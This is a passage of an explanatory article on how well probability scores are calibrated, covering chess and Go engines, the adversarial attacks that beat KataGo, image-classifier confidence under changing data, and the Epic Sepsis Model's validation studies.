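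The program then worked backwards from those positions, assuming that it would always choose the move leading to the highest score and its opponent the move leading to the lowest. This procedure, called minimax, gave the current position a new score that took the next few moves into account. Samuel used the new score to correct the old one. If the new score was higher, the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour and less to those that had counted against it.

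Two versions of Samuel's checkers program, Alpha and Beta, played each other. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game and copied Alpha's if Alpha won. Samuel reports that in 8 to 10 hours of machine time, the program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it.

This procedure did not tie the size of a score to the share of games won. In another version, which memorised positions, Samuel deliberately distorted the scale. With two kings against one, almost every move still led to a win eventually, so the scores did not favour moves that made progress. He made the program reduce a score slightly for every move between the current position and the win, so that a quick win scored higher than a slow one, although both were certain.

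Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, does something similar. When its search finds a forced route to an endgame that its tables list as won, the program starts from a score of 200 pawns and subtracts a hundredth of a pawn for each half-move needed to get there. Stockfish's documentation gives the example of 199.50, which means that the program can reach such an endgame in 25 moves.

### Learning from the final result

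Later programs learned their scores from how games ended. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo in three stages. In the first, a network learned to predict the moves of strong human players from 30 million positions on an online Go server. It predicted 57% of the moves correctly. In the second, a copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to choose moves that had led to wins. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

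Finally, the researchers trained a value network to predict the winner from a position, with a win coded as +1 and a loss as −1. They first tried training it on complete human games. Consecutive positions in a Go game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network could memorise how each game ended. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new games. A Go game lasts about 150 moves, so 30 million positions from complete games provide only about 200,000 results to learn from.

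The solution was to have the improved network play 30 million games against itself and take one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on the test positions. The earlier test error of 0.37 probably came from a different kind of game, so part of the drop may only mean that self-play games are easier to predict. The small gap between training and test error is better evidence that the network was no longer memorising.

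AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, did without human games altogether. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started with a single network whose settings were random. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and a value v for the expected result. Training repeats the following steps:

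1. The program plays both sides of a game and searches ahead before each move, using the network's current move probabilities and values.
2. The rules of the game determine the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
3. Training adjusts the network so that v moves closer to z for the positions in the game, and so that its move probabilities move closer to the choices the search made.
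4. The program plays its next games with the adjusted network.

The value part of the training loss is (z − v)². Like the Brier score, this squared error is lowest on average when v equals the expected outcome. If a position leads to 60 wins, 20 draws and 20 losses in 100 games, the best v is 0.4. In a game without draws, a v of 0.4 corresponds to a 70% chance of winning. If draws are possible, v alone doesn't determine the chance of winning, since 40 wins and 60 draws also give 0.4.

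This training brings the value closer to a forecast, but only of games the program plays against itself. The AlphaGo paper defines the value as the average result when the same player makes all the remaining moves for both sides. A position that can be won only with 20 exact moves may therefore have a high value for a program that finds them all and a low value for a player who doesn't. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better when its values were learned from the games of its stronger network rather than its weaker one.

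AlphaZero overtook the 2016 version of Stockfish after four hours of training and later played a 100-game match against Stockfish without a loss. Those results measure how well it chose moves, but not whether games from positions it valued at 0.4 had an average result of 0.4.

### How a distorted score can still find the best move

Suppose a chess program can move its knight or its rook, and the opponent has two replies to each move. The table gives a cautious score and a bold score for each of the four resulting positions. Both scores rank the positions in the same order, but the bold scores are much higher.

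| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Cautious score | Bold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Attack | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Knight | Retreat | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Rook | Attack | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Rook | Retreat | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The opponent attacks in both cases, because that leaves the program with the lower score. On the cautious scale, the knight move is therefore worth 0.60 and the rook move 0.55. On the bold scale they are worth 0.90 and 0.80, so the program moves its knight whichever scale it uses.

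But 60% and 90% are very different chances of winning. Suppose a spectator can pay 75 for a bet that returns 100 if the program wins. She should refuse the bet if the program's chance is 60% and take it if the chance is 90%. If the 60% score is calibrated but she trusts the 90% score, she loses 15 per bet on average.

A pure minimax search chooses the same move under any distortion that preserves the order of the scores. Most modern programs depend a little more on the scale. AlphaGo's search follows many lines of play and averages the scores of the positions it reaches, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. If it tried both replies equally often in the example, the knight would average 0.65 and the rook 0.75 on the cautious scale, so the rook would look better. On the bold scale, the knight would look better, with an average of 0.935 against 0.895. A longer search spends more time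 on the opponent's stronger replies, which brings the averages closer to the minimax values.

Stockfish also relies on the scale of its scores to skip some lines of play, on the assumption that a single move can change the score only by a limited amount. Scaling up every score without adjusting that limit would change its play. Programmers can tune such limits by testing which version wins more games, without needing calibrated scores. Any search that chooses the highest score will also tend to choose overrated positions.

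### Turning a score into a chance of winning

Chess programs have traditionally shown their scores in pawns, a unit that is hard to interpret because equal steps don't change the likely result equally. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that a one-pawn disadvantage is usually defensible and a two-pawn disadvantage usually lost, while going from 10 pawns to 11 makes no difference. Stockfish's developers have since tied the unit to results, so that +1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning and 0.00 means an almost certain draw.

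The conversion uses an S-shaped curve:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp((a − x)/b))

Here x is the program's internal score, a is the score at which it wins half its games, and b determines how gradually the chance of winning rises with x. Replacing x with −x gives the chance of losing, and the remaining probability is the chance of a draw. Both a and b depend on how much material is left on the board. An early version used the move number instead, because a score of +1 is more likely to lead to a win in the early middlegame than in a late endgame, according to *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020), a page on Next Chess Move, a site that tests new versions of Stockfish.

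The developers fit the curve to games between nearly equal versions of Stockfish, in which each side has one minute for the game plus 0.6 seconds per move. They refit it as the program changes. The update of 1 September 2026, which Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reproduces, used 109 million positions from about two million games. It lowered the parameter *a* from 385 to 304 at a reference amount of material, so the program now shows about 1.00 pawns for a position where it used to show 0.78.

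The update changes only the displayed numbers, not how Stockfish plays. It recalibrates them because recent versions were winning half their games from lower internal scores than the old curve assumed. The previous update, in January, had moved the constant in the opposite direction, from 377 to 385 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119*, 2026).

A contributor to the forum thread *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output* notes that such a percentage depends on the collection of games and on which features of a position are considered. Games between two copies of Stockfish are a poor comparison for a human player's own games. The website Lichess uses a much flatter curve, based on rapid games between strong human players. The thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* includes the formula and a question about whether it still suits recent versions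 of Stockfish. The table compares the Lichess curve with Stockfish's own, using the constants from September 2026. The expected score counts a draw as half a win.

| Displayed score | Stockfish against itself: chance of winning | Stockfish against itself: expected score | Lichess formula: expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 8% | 54% | 55% |
| +1 | 50% | 75% | 59% |
| +2 | 99% | nearly 100% | 68% |

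The comparison is rough, because Lichess's formula stays fixed while Stockfish's developers keep changing how large an advantage one displayed pawn represents. But the difference at +2 is too large for those changes to explain. A player who is two pawns behind and trusts Stockfish's curve would resign. Lichess's formula still gives that player an expected score of about 32% of a point, because human opponents often fail to win such positions. Both curves could be calibrated for the kind of game each one describes.

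Since July 2019, the networks of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method, have had separate outputs for the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Before then, the program counted a draw as half a win, so a score of 0.5 could mean either that a draw was likely or that both sides had good winning chances. In one drawn game of a computer championship, Stockfish showed 0.0 from move 22 onwards, whereas Leela estimated the chance of a draw at below 50% until move 50. One game can't show which program was better calibrated, but Leela's output at least distinguished a position in which both sides had winning chances from a likely draw.

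Leela's percentages also come from games between programs. Haque (2021) reports that the networks Leela used in tournaments learned from the recorded games of other, weaker Leela networks. The tournament networks therefore learned to predict the weaker networks' results rather than the results of their own games against themselves.

The developers have since added a correction for human games. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) explains that users can enter the players' ratings, and the program adjusts its percentages for how accurately such players play and for the gap between them. At default settings, strong networks put the chance of a draw at about 58% in the starting position. In *Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games*, setting the rating to 2800, the level of the best human players, lowered the estimated chance of a draw throughout the game being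 analysed. Rating Black 100 points above White then raised Black's estimated chance of winning.

This correction changes the percentages but doesn't weaken the search. Leela still finds combinations that players with those ratings would miss, and it still calculates its estimate as if they would find them. A user who wants a forecast has to know to choose the settings that Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) gives for realistic percentages in a particular match, rather than those it gives for keeping an objective evaluation of the moves.

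### Near certainty in lost positions

A value learned from self-play can also be badly wrong in positions that self-play rarely produces. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though KataGo was searching deeply enough to play better than any human. Amateurs could beat the same opponent, so its wins did not come from general skill at Go.

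In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. KataGo's error was that it often treated a large group of its own stones as safe when the group formed a ring and the opponent was about to capture it. In most of these games, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99% until late in the game. The estimate then fell sharply, often just one move before the capture. The opponent's value network, which had been trained on games of this kind, gave less extreme estimates that changed more gradually.

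A calibrated 99% forecast should fail about once in 100 games. Against this opponent, KataGo lost nearly every game. A calibration check on ordinary self-play games could easily miss the problem, because positions like these would hardly affect the average.

More search reduced the error but did not remove it. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which would take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Human players used the same weakness to beat several other top programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, beat KataGo after giving it nine free stones at the start. A human professional would be virtually certain to win with that advantage.

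KataGo's developer began to repair the fault in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from such positions. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a new version, even though that version searched very little. But KataGo had learned to handle only the old examples, not close variations on them. When Wang and colleagues trained their opponent further against the repaired program, the opponent won 47% of 400 games, even with KataGo searching much more deeply.

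Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more thorough repairs, always against newly trained opponents:

- **More practice positions.** KataGo's developer kept adding difficult positions to its training. The strongest version from the end of 2023 nevertheless lost 91% of games to an opponent that exploited a different error, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. A stronger version from May 2024 lost 56% of games to a variation on the ring, even when it searched 65,536 positions per move.
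- **Repeated rounds of attack and repair.** The researchers alternately trained an opponent and a defender for nine rounds. With a modest amount of search, the final defender could beat all the opponents from earlier rounds. A new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat it in 81% of games at a moderate level of search.
- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, which might make it hard to recognise a large ring. The researchers trained a professional-level program on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It misjudged rings too.

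Human players find the variations on the ring similar and equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's networks generalised poorly from one to another.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent that makes the same mistakes. If both sides rate a ring as safe, neither tries to capture it, and the side that owns it may win. The result then enters the training data as a correct prediction.

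## Confidence scores of image classifiers on unfamiliar pictures

Image classifiers mostly learn from pictures that people have labelled, so their own mistakes do not enter the training data as they can in self-play. Their confidence can still differ widely from the share of pictures they get right, and the gap often grows when the pictures come from a new camera, hospital or region.

### From raw scores to shares that add up to one

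A classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, such as cat, dog and fox. For each picture, it computes a raw score for every class, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

share of class k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the raw score of class k, and the sum runs over all the classes. If the raw scores are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier outputs "cat" with a confidence of 0.67.

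Softmax turns any three numbers into shares that add up to 1. If every raw score were ten times as large, the share for cat would be above 0.9999, but the classifier would give the same answers and be right just as often. The shares add up to 1 even for a picture of a chair, which belongs to none of the three classes.

Only training can bring the shares a classifier gives to each class close to real frequencies. Designers usually train classifiers on the logarithmic score, which here is minus the logarithm of the share given to the correct class. With unlimited data, the best possible fit would be calibrated. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues explain that real networks can still be poorly calibrated, because they may fit their limited training data too closely or be unable to represent the true probabilities.

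### How more accurate networks became overconfident

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities when choosing between two classes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this was no longer true. They compared LeNet, an older design with 5 layers, and ResNet, a newer one with 110, on small pictures from 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. ResNet was right more often, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.165, against LeNet's 0.049.

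The logarithmic score helps explain this. Suppose the raw scores for a training picture are 2, 1 and 0, and the class with the highest score is correct. The loss is 0.41. Doubling the raw scores to 4, 2 and 0 cuts it to 0.14, even though the answer stays the same. If the class with the lowest score is the correct one, doubling raises the loss from 2.41 to 4.14. A large network eventually gets almost all of its training pictures right, so increasing the raw scores keeps reducing its training loss. It still makes mistakes on new pictures, and the larger scores give those wrong answers higher confidence.

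Guo and colleagues saw this happen during training. In the later stages, one network's error rate on test pictures fell from 29% to 27%, while its probabilities for the same pictures got worse, as measured by the logarithmic score.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" reports that calibration got worse as networks became deeper or wider, and when they used batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range during training. Weight decay, a penalty on large internal weights, improved calibration, even beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. Designers who tune weight decay only for accuracy will therefore tend to use too little of it for good calibration. The paper does not claim to show that these changes caused the overconfidence.

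### Dividing the scores by a temperature

Guo and colleagues found that a simple correction, temperature scaling, usually worked best. It divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature, before applying softmax. With a temperature of 2, the scores 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1.65 and 1, so the shares are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Cat is still the top class, but its confidence has fallen from 0.67 to 0.51.

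A temperature above 1 makes the shares more equal, and a temperature below 1 makes them more extreme. The order of the classes never changes, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same. Engineers fit the temperature after training:

1. They set aside labelled pictures that the network did not train on.
2. They record the network's raw scores for those pictures and leave the network itself unchanged.
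3. They choose the T that gives the lowest average logarithmic loss on those pictures, which takes a fraction of a second.

Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 such pictures raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, assigned to the three classes in any order. The top class is correct for 51 pictures, the second for 30 and the third for 19. The average loss is 1.09 at a temperature of 1, 1.02 at 2 and 1.04 at 4. The loss is lowest at a temperature of almost exactly 2, which gives the top class a confidence of 0.51, matching the 51 correct answers. Real pictures have many different patterns of scores, but the same temperature has to be used for all of them.

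It often does so surprisingly well. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, it reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. A more flexible correction, which could mix the scores of all 100 classes, instead raised the ECE to 0.255. That correction had about 10,000 settings to fit with only 5,000 pictures.

The method assumes that later pictures come from the same source as the ones set aside. Suppose the camera lens gets dirty, and the network produces scores of 2, 1 and 0 for each of 100 blurred pictures. The top class is correct for only 40 of them, the second for 33 and the third for 27. A temperature of about 5 would give the right confidence, 0.40, but the classifier still uses the old temperature of 2 and reports 0.51. The scores are the same as before, so the error can't be detected without the labels of the blurred pictures.

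### Pictures degraded step by step

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested how well such corrections work as pictures get worse. They applied 16 kinds of damage, such as blur, at five strengths each to pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small images, and ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Ideally, a network's confidence would fall by as much as its accuracy.

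The researchers compared an uncorrected network with several alternatives, including temperature scaling fitted on undamaged pictures. They tested dropout, which repeats a prediction many times with random parts of the network switched off and averages the results. They also tested ensembles, which average the probabilities from ten networks, each trained separately from a different random start. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across all the damaged versions. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the versions exceeded.

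| | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, uncorrected | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling helped overall, but its error rose sharply as damage to the pictures increased. In a separate test on advertising data, it gave a worse Brier score than no correction once the researchers scrambled some of the inputs.

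Ensembles stayed better calibrated because averaging lowers confidence where the networks disagree. If one network gives cat 0.9 and dog 0.1 and another gives the reverse, the average is 0.5 for each. On clear pictures the networks mostly agree, so their average stays high. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated on badly damaged pictures than ordinary ones, so the benefit did not come simply from size. About five networks gave most of the improvement, but they needed roughly five times the computing and storage of one.

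An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members make, as when all the storm forecasts predicted that Hurricane Lee would weaken. The ranking of the methods also changed between tests. On handwritten digits, a method that treats each of the network's weights as uncertain did best, but the researchers found it hard to use on larger problems. When they gave the digit classifiers images without digits, most methods still produced high confidence scores.

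### Newer networks that start out too cautious

By 2021, it was no longer clear that more accurate networks were more overconfident. Minderer and colleagues at Google compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Some of the newest, including vision transformers, were both highly accurate and well calibrated. Their calibration still worsened as pictures became more degraded, but more slowly than that of older designs. The amount of data used for early training did not explain the difference, and the researchers suspected that the networks' structure mattered more.

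Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three later designs were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. An older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time but had an ECE of only 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively.

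Damaged pictures tend to lower a network's accuracy more than its confidence. For an underconfident network, this can improve calibration. Suppose a network is right 86% of the time on clear pictures with an average confidence of 77%, and blur reduces its accuracy to 70% but its confidence only to 68%. The gap between accuracy and confidence shrinks from 9 points to 2. If engineers had first raised the network's confidence to match its accuracy on clear pictures, it would be overconfident on the blurred ones.

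Hekler and colleagues observed this pattern in the three newer designs, whose expected calibration error (ECE) fell as the damage increased. For one of them, EVA, temperature scaling left the ECE 0.034 higher than no correction did at the highest level of damage. The uncorrected network did better there because two errors partly cancelled out, which users can't rely on. The designs also ranked differently on four sets of medical images. Convolutional networks, which work from small neighbouring areas as KataGo's does, were better calibrated there than transformers, whether the design was old or new.

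### New scanners, hospitals and drawings

Artificial blur is easy to control, but results obtained with it don't always carry over to real changes. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore tested 420 networks on eight collections with natural differences between familiar and unfamiliar pictures:

| Task | Familiar pictures | Unfamiliar pictures |
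|---|---|---|
| Breast density in mammograms | One scanner model | Mostly other scanner models |
| Disease in chest X-rays | One collection | Another, with different scanners, patients and disease rates |
| Diabetic eye disease | One large collection | Two others, with different equipment and locations |
| Tumours in tissue samples | Three hospitals | Two hospitals with different staining |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | Some locations | Other locations |
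| 345 kinds of object | Photographs | Sketches, paintings, clip art and other drawings |
| Broad classes of objects and animals (two collections) | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes of the same classes |

A foundation model is a large network that has already learned from a broad collection of pictures. Networks adapted from foundation models were better calibrated on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures than networks trained from scratch, whichever correction the researchers used. A comparison of networks of the same size suggested that the earlier training was responsible. Minderer and colleagues found that more early training data had no consistent effect on calibration, but they mainly compared different amounts of such data, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Foundation models also benefited from correction afterwards.

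Combining three networks also improved calibration on unfamiliar pictures with every correction method. Fitting a temperature to each network before averaging worked better on unfamiliar pictures than fitting one temperature to the average, but the reverse was usually true on familiar pictures.

Averaging probably explains this. Suppose three calibrated networks each have an average confidence of 80% and are right 80% of the time. Where they choose different classes, their averaged shares are less extreme, so the ensemble's confidence is below 80%. Its accuracy is usually higher than theirs, perhaps 84%. The ensemble is therefore underconfident on familiar pictures, so its accuracy can fall somewhat on unfamiliar ones before it becomes overconfident. Fitting a temperature after averaging removes that margin.

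Roschewitz and colleagues recommend adding irrelevant pictures when fitting the temperature for a single network. They used photographs of textures, about one for every ten ordinary pictures set aside, and labeled each as equally likely to belong to any class. Fitting these labels raises the temperature. In the example with 100 pictures, adding ten texture pictures that also have scores of 2, 1 and 0 raises the best temperature from 2 to about 2.2 and lowers the confidence from 0.51 to 0.49.

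This improved single networks' calibration on unfamiliar pictures in all eight collections, even when the textures looked nothing like the task's images. It sometimes made calibration on familiar pictures much worse, and it often harmed the calibration of ensembles, whose confidence scores already allow for a drop in accuracy. How much to lower confidence depends on how unfamiliar the later pictures will be, which nobody knows when fitting the temperature.

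Designers can also train a network to give less extreme confidence scores. One method, label smoothing, sets the target for the correct class slightly below 1, so ever larger scores no longer reduce the training loss. Another, entropy regularisation, rewards the network for spreading its confidence more evenly across the classes. Without later correction, using both methods together gave the lowest ECE on unfamiliar pictures in seven of the eight collections. After correction, no training method was consistently better than ordinary training.

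Some methods adjust the temperature to the pictures. One compares the network's internal representation of each picture with those of the training pictures. It greatly improved the confidence scores for mammograms, made little difference in many other collections and sometimes worsened the scores for tissue samples. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) instead uses labelled examples from several settings to learn how the temperature should vary. Roschewitz and colleagues consider this highly impractical because it requires collecting examples in advance that reliably cover the changes that will occur later.

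### When only the pictures change

A correction can do more if its designers make assumptions about how the new setting differs. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, ICML 2026) assumes that the mix of pictures changes but that any given picture has the same chance of belonging to each class as before. It also assumes that unlabelled pictures from the new setting are available.

Under these assumptions, they prove that a given confidence keeps its old accuracy exactly when the pictures that receive it have the same average true chance of being classified correctly in both settings. The orchard's low group broke this condition when trees with a true chance of 0.3 replaced a mixture of trees with true chances of 0.1 and 0.3. The condition can still hold when the collection of pictures as a whole changes a great deal.

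In one example, each picture is a single number x, and both the classifier's confidence and its true chance of being right depend only on how far x is from zero. At both −1 and 1, the confidence is 0.75 but the true chance is 0.5. If the new setting has more pictures near 1 and fewer near −1, the classifier is still right half the time when its confidence is 0.75. The change of setting leaves the calibration as it was, so engineers also have to calibrate the classifier on the old pictures.

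The method adds a second output to the network, which learns to estimate the true chances from the labelled old pictures. Training then compares old and new pictures with similar confidence scores and adjusts the network to bring the two groups' average estimated chances closer together.

In one test, a small network learned from two collections of handwritten digits and then read house numbers in street photographs. Its ECE was 0.619 without correction, 0.613 with temperature scaling, and 0.215 with the new method. A comparison method that used labels from the street photographs reduced it to 0.010. For two larger networks, the ECE was 0.368 and 0.384 with the new method, and below 0.01 for both when labels were used.

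I would not expect the remaining gap to close easily.

The remaining gap may arise partly because the second output has learned about true chances only from handwritten digits. If the network misreads a photographed 7 as a 1, the second output uses the same internal representation and may make the same mistake. The method also no longer applies if its main assumption fails, which is that the chance attached to a given picture stays the same. The plain-language summary of *Expectation Consistency Loss* gives the example of X-rays from a hospital with different equipment. If the new machine makes healthy tissue look brighter, a pattern that used to mean disease may now be normal.

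### What labelled pictures add

Without labels from the new setting, engineers can often reduce the error by using an ensemble or starting from a foundation model, but this doesn't reveal how much error remains. If they know that only the proportions of the classes have changed, they can estimate the new proportions from unlabelled pictures and correct the shares for them, as the grower could after a dry spring. If only the mix of pictures has changed, they can give more weight to the old pictures that resemble the new ones. Dong and colleagues note that this becomes unstable when the weights are large. For example, if blurred pictures were 1% of the old collection and are half of the new one, each old blurred picture counts 50 times. Weighting cannot correct for blurred pictures if the old collection had none.

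Unlabelled pictures can't show which of these assumptions is true or how often the classifier is right. If it gives 1,000 new X-rays a confidence of 0.8, the images and scores would be identical whether 800 of its answers were right or only 600. A doctor who sees "80%" beside a diagnosis can't tell from that number which is the case.

A modest number of labelled pictures can resolve much of this problem, because only one number, the temperature, has to be estimated. With 100 labelled pictures from the dirty camera, the observed accuracy typically differs from the true accuracy by about 5 percentage points, so the engineers could usually tell an accuracy of 40% from a stated confidence of 51%. They could then raise the temperature from 2 to about 5, which would lower the confidence to 40%. The classifier would still make just as many mistakes, and its corrected confidence would be only slightly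 above the one-in-three chance of guessing correctly among three classes.

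## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

A hospital can check a risk score against what later happened to its patients. But doctors and nurses treat those patients in the meantime, partly because of the score, and the treatment can change the outcome. They also choose which tests to order, so some of the data behind the score reflect what they already suspect.

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors want to treat it within hours, but it is hard to recognise early, and no single test can diagnose it. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of the health-record software made by the American company Epic Systems, gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals used its revised version in August 2025, and that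 more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

### From a patient's record to an alert

Epic built the original model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and turns the sum s into a probability:

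risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

The facts include age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and procedures. To use invented weights, suppose a patient starts with a sum of −4, which means an estimated risk of 1.8%. A fast pulse adds 0.7 and raises the estimate to 3.6%. If a doctor then orders antibiotics, the order adds 0.9 and raises it to 8.3%. The original model did use antibiotics as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun to treat an infection.

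The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the threshold at which the software alerts staff. With a threshold of 6, it would alert them about the invented patient only after the doctor had ordered the antibiotics.

*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) describes the score as the estimated probability that the patient will develop sepsis. Epic took its training outcomes from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher at the University of Michigan's health system, objected to both choices, telling Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that hospitals bill differently and that clinicians miss some cases of sepsis. A model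 trained this way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, which may be hours after it began.

### The test at Michigan Medicine

Singh and his colleagues tested the model on 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, counted a hospitalisation as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They also counted it if it had a sepsis diagnosis code together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. About 7% of the hospitalisations qualified. With an alert threshold of 6, the results were:

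| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis, compared with about 5% of those it did not flag. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well the scores rank patients, was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

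Most of the patients the model correctly flagged were already getting prompt treatment. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment an alert could have sped up.

The researchers also plotted scores against observed frequencies and judged the calibration poor. The 12% figure alone can't show this, because it covers everyone who reached a score of 6, including patients who later scored much higher.

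### Epic's reply and the dispute over timing

Epic's spokesperson cited the same 183 patients in the model's defence. The company told TechTarget, in *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, that the model is meant to find patients whom clinicians might otherwise miss and can identify them up to four hours earlier. The spokesperson also said that Michigan's researchers had skipped the tuning that should come before real use and had picked a threshold low enough to produce many false positives. The company added that its customers can see the full formula.

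A higher threshold would have reduced the false alerts, but the model would then have missed more than 1,709 cases. The AUC would have stayed the same because it doesn't depend on a threshold. Aquino reports that when Epic set a low threshold of 4%, 16% of flagged patients had sepsis, which is not much better than Michigan's result. The objection about tuning is stronger, since the Michigan study doesn't show how well a locally adjusted model would have done.

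Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. The definition can change whether an alert counts as early or late. Suppose a patient becomes septic at noon, the score crosses the threshold at five and a doctor orders antibiotics at six. The alert was an hour early if onset is defined as the doctor's order, but five hours late if it is defined as the start of the patient's illness.

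Evidence from Colorado suggests that late alerts were common. Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked for Epic, identified sepsis from billing codes, as Epic had, and found an AUC of 0.73 across five hospitals. But the score typically reached 5, their threshold, seven hours after staff first drew blood for a lactate test, which is used to detect sepsis.

A later Michigan study excluded the scores that came after clinicians had begun to act. HealthITAnalytics reports that the model was about 53% accurate before anyone had ordered a blood culture. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes the model as no better than a coin toss on data from before any treatment or medical test. Jenna Wiens, one of the study's researchers, suspected that some of the model's inputs encoded the clinicians' own suspicions. If so, a good AUC over a whole hospital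 stay partly reflects what clinicians already suspected.

### Why a score can fail in another hospital

A score can do worse in a new place because the patients differ, even without any difference over timing. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that a study of nine hospitals found the original model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. In such hospitals, many patients without sepsis also have abnormal vital signs and test results.

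The mix of patients strongly affects the AUC. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) evaluated the revised model at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, and found an AUC of 0.89 over 198,494 hospital visits. About two thirds of these were emergency visits by people who then went home, only 0.3% of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom a ward would use the model, 10% had sepsis and the model ranked them much less well, with an AUC of 0.75.

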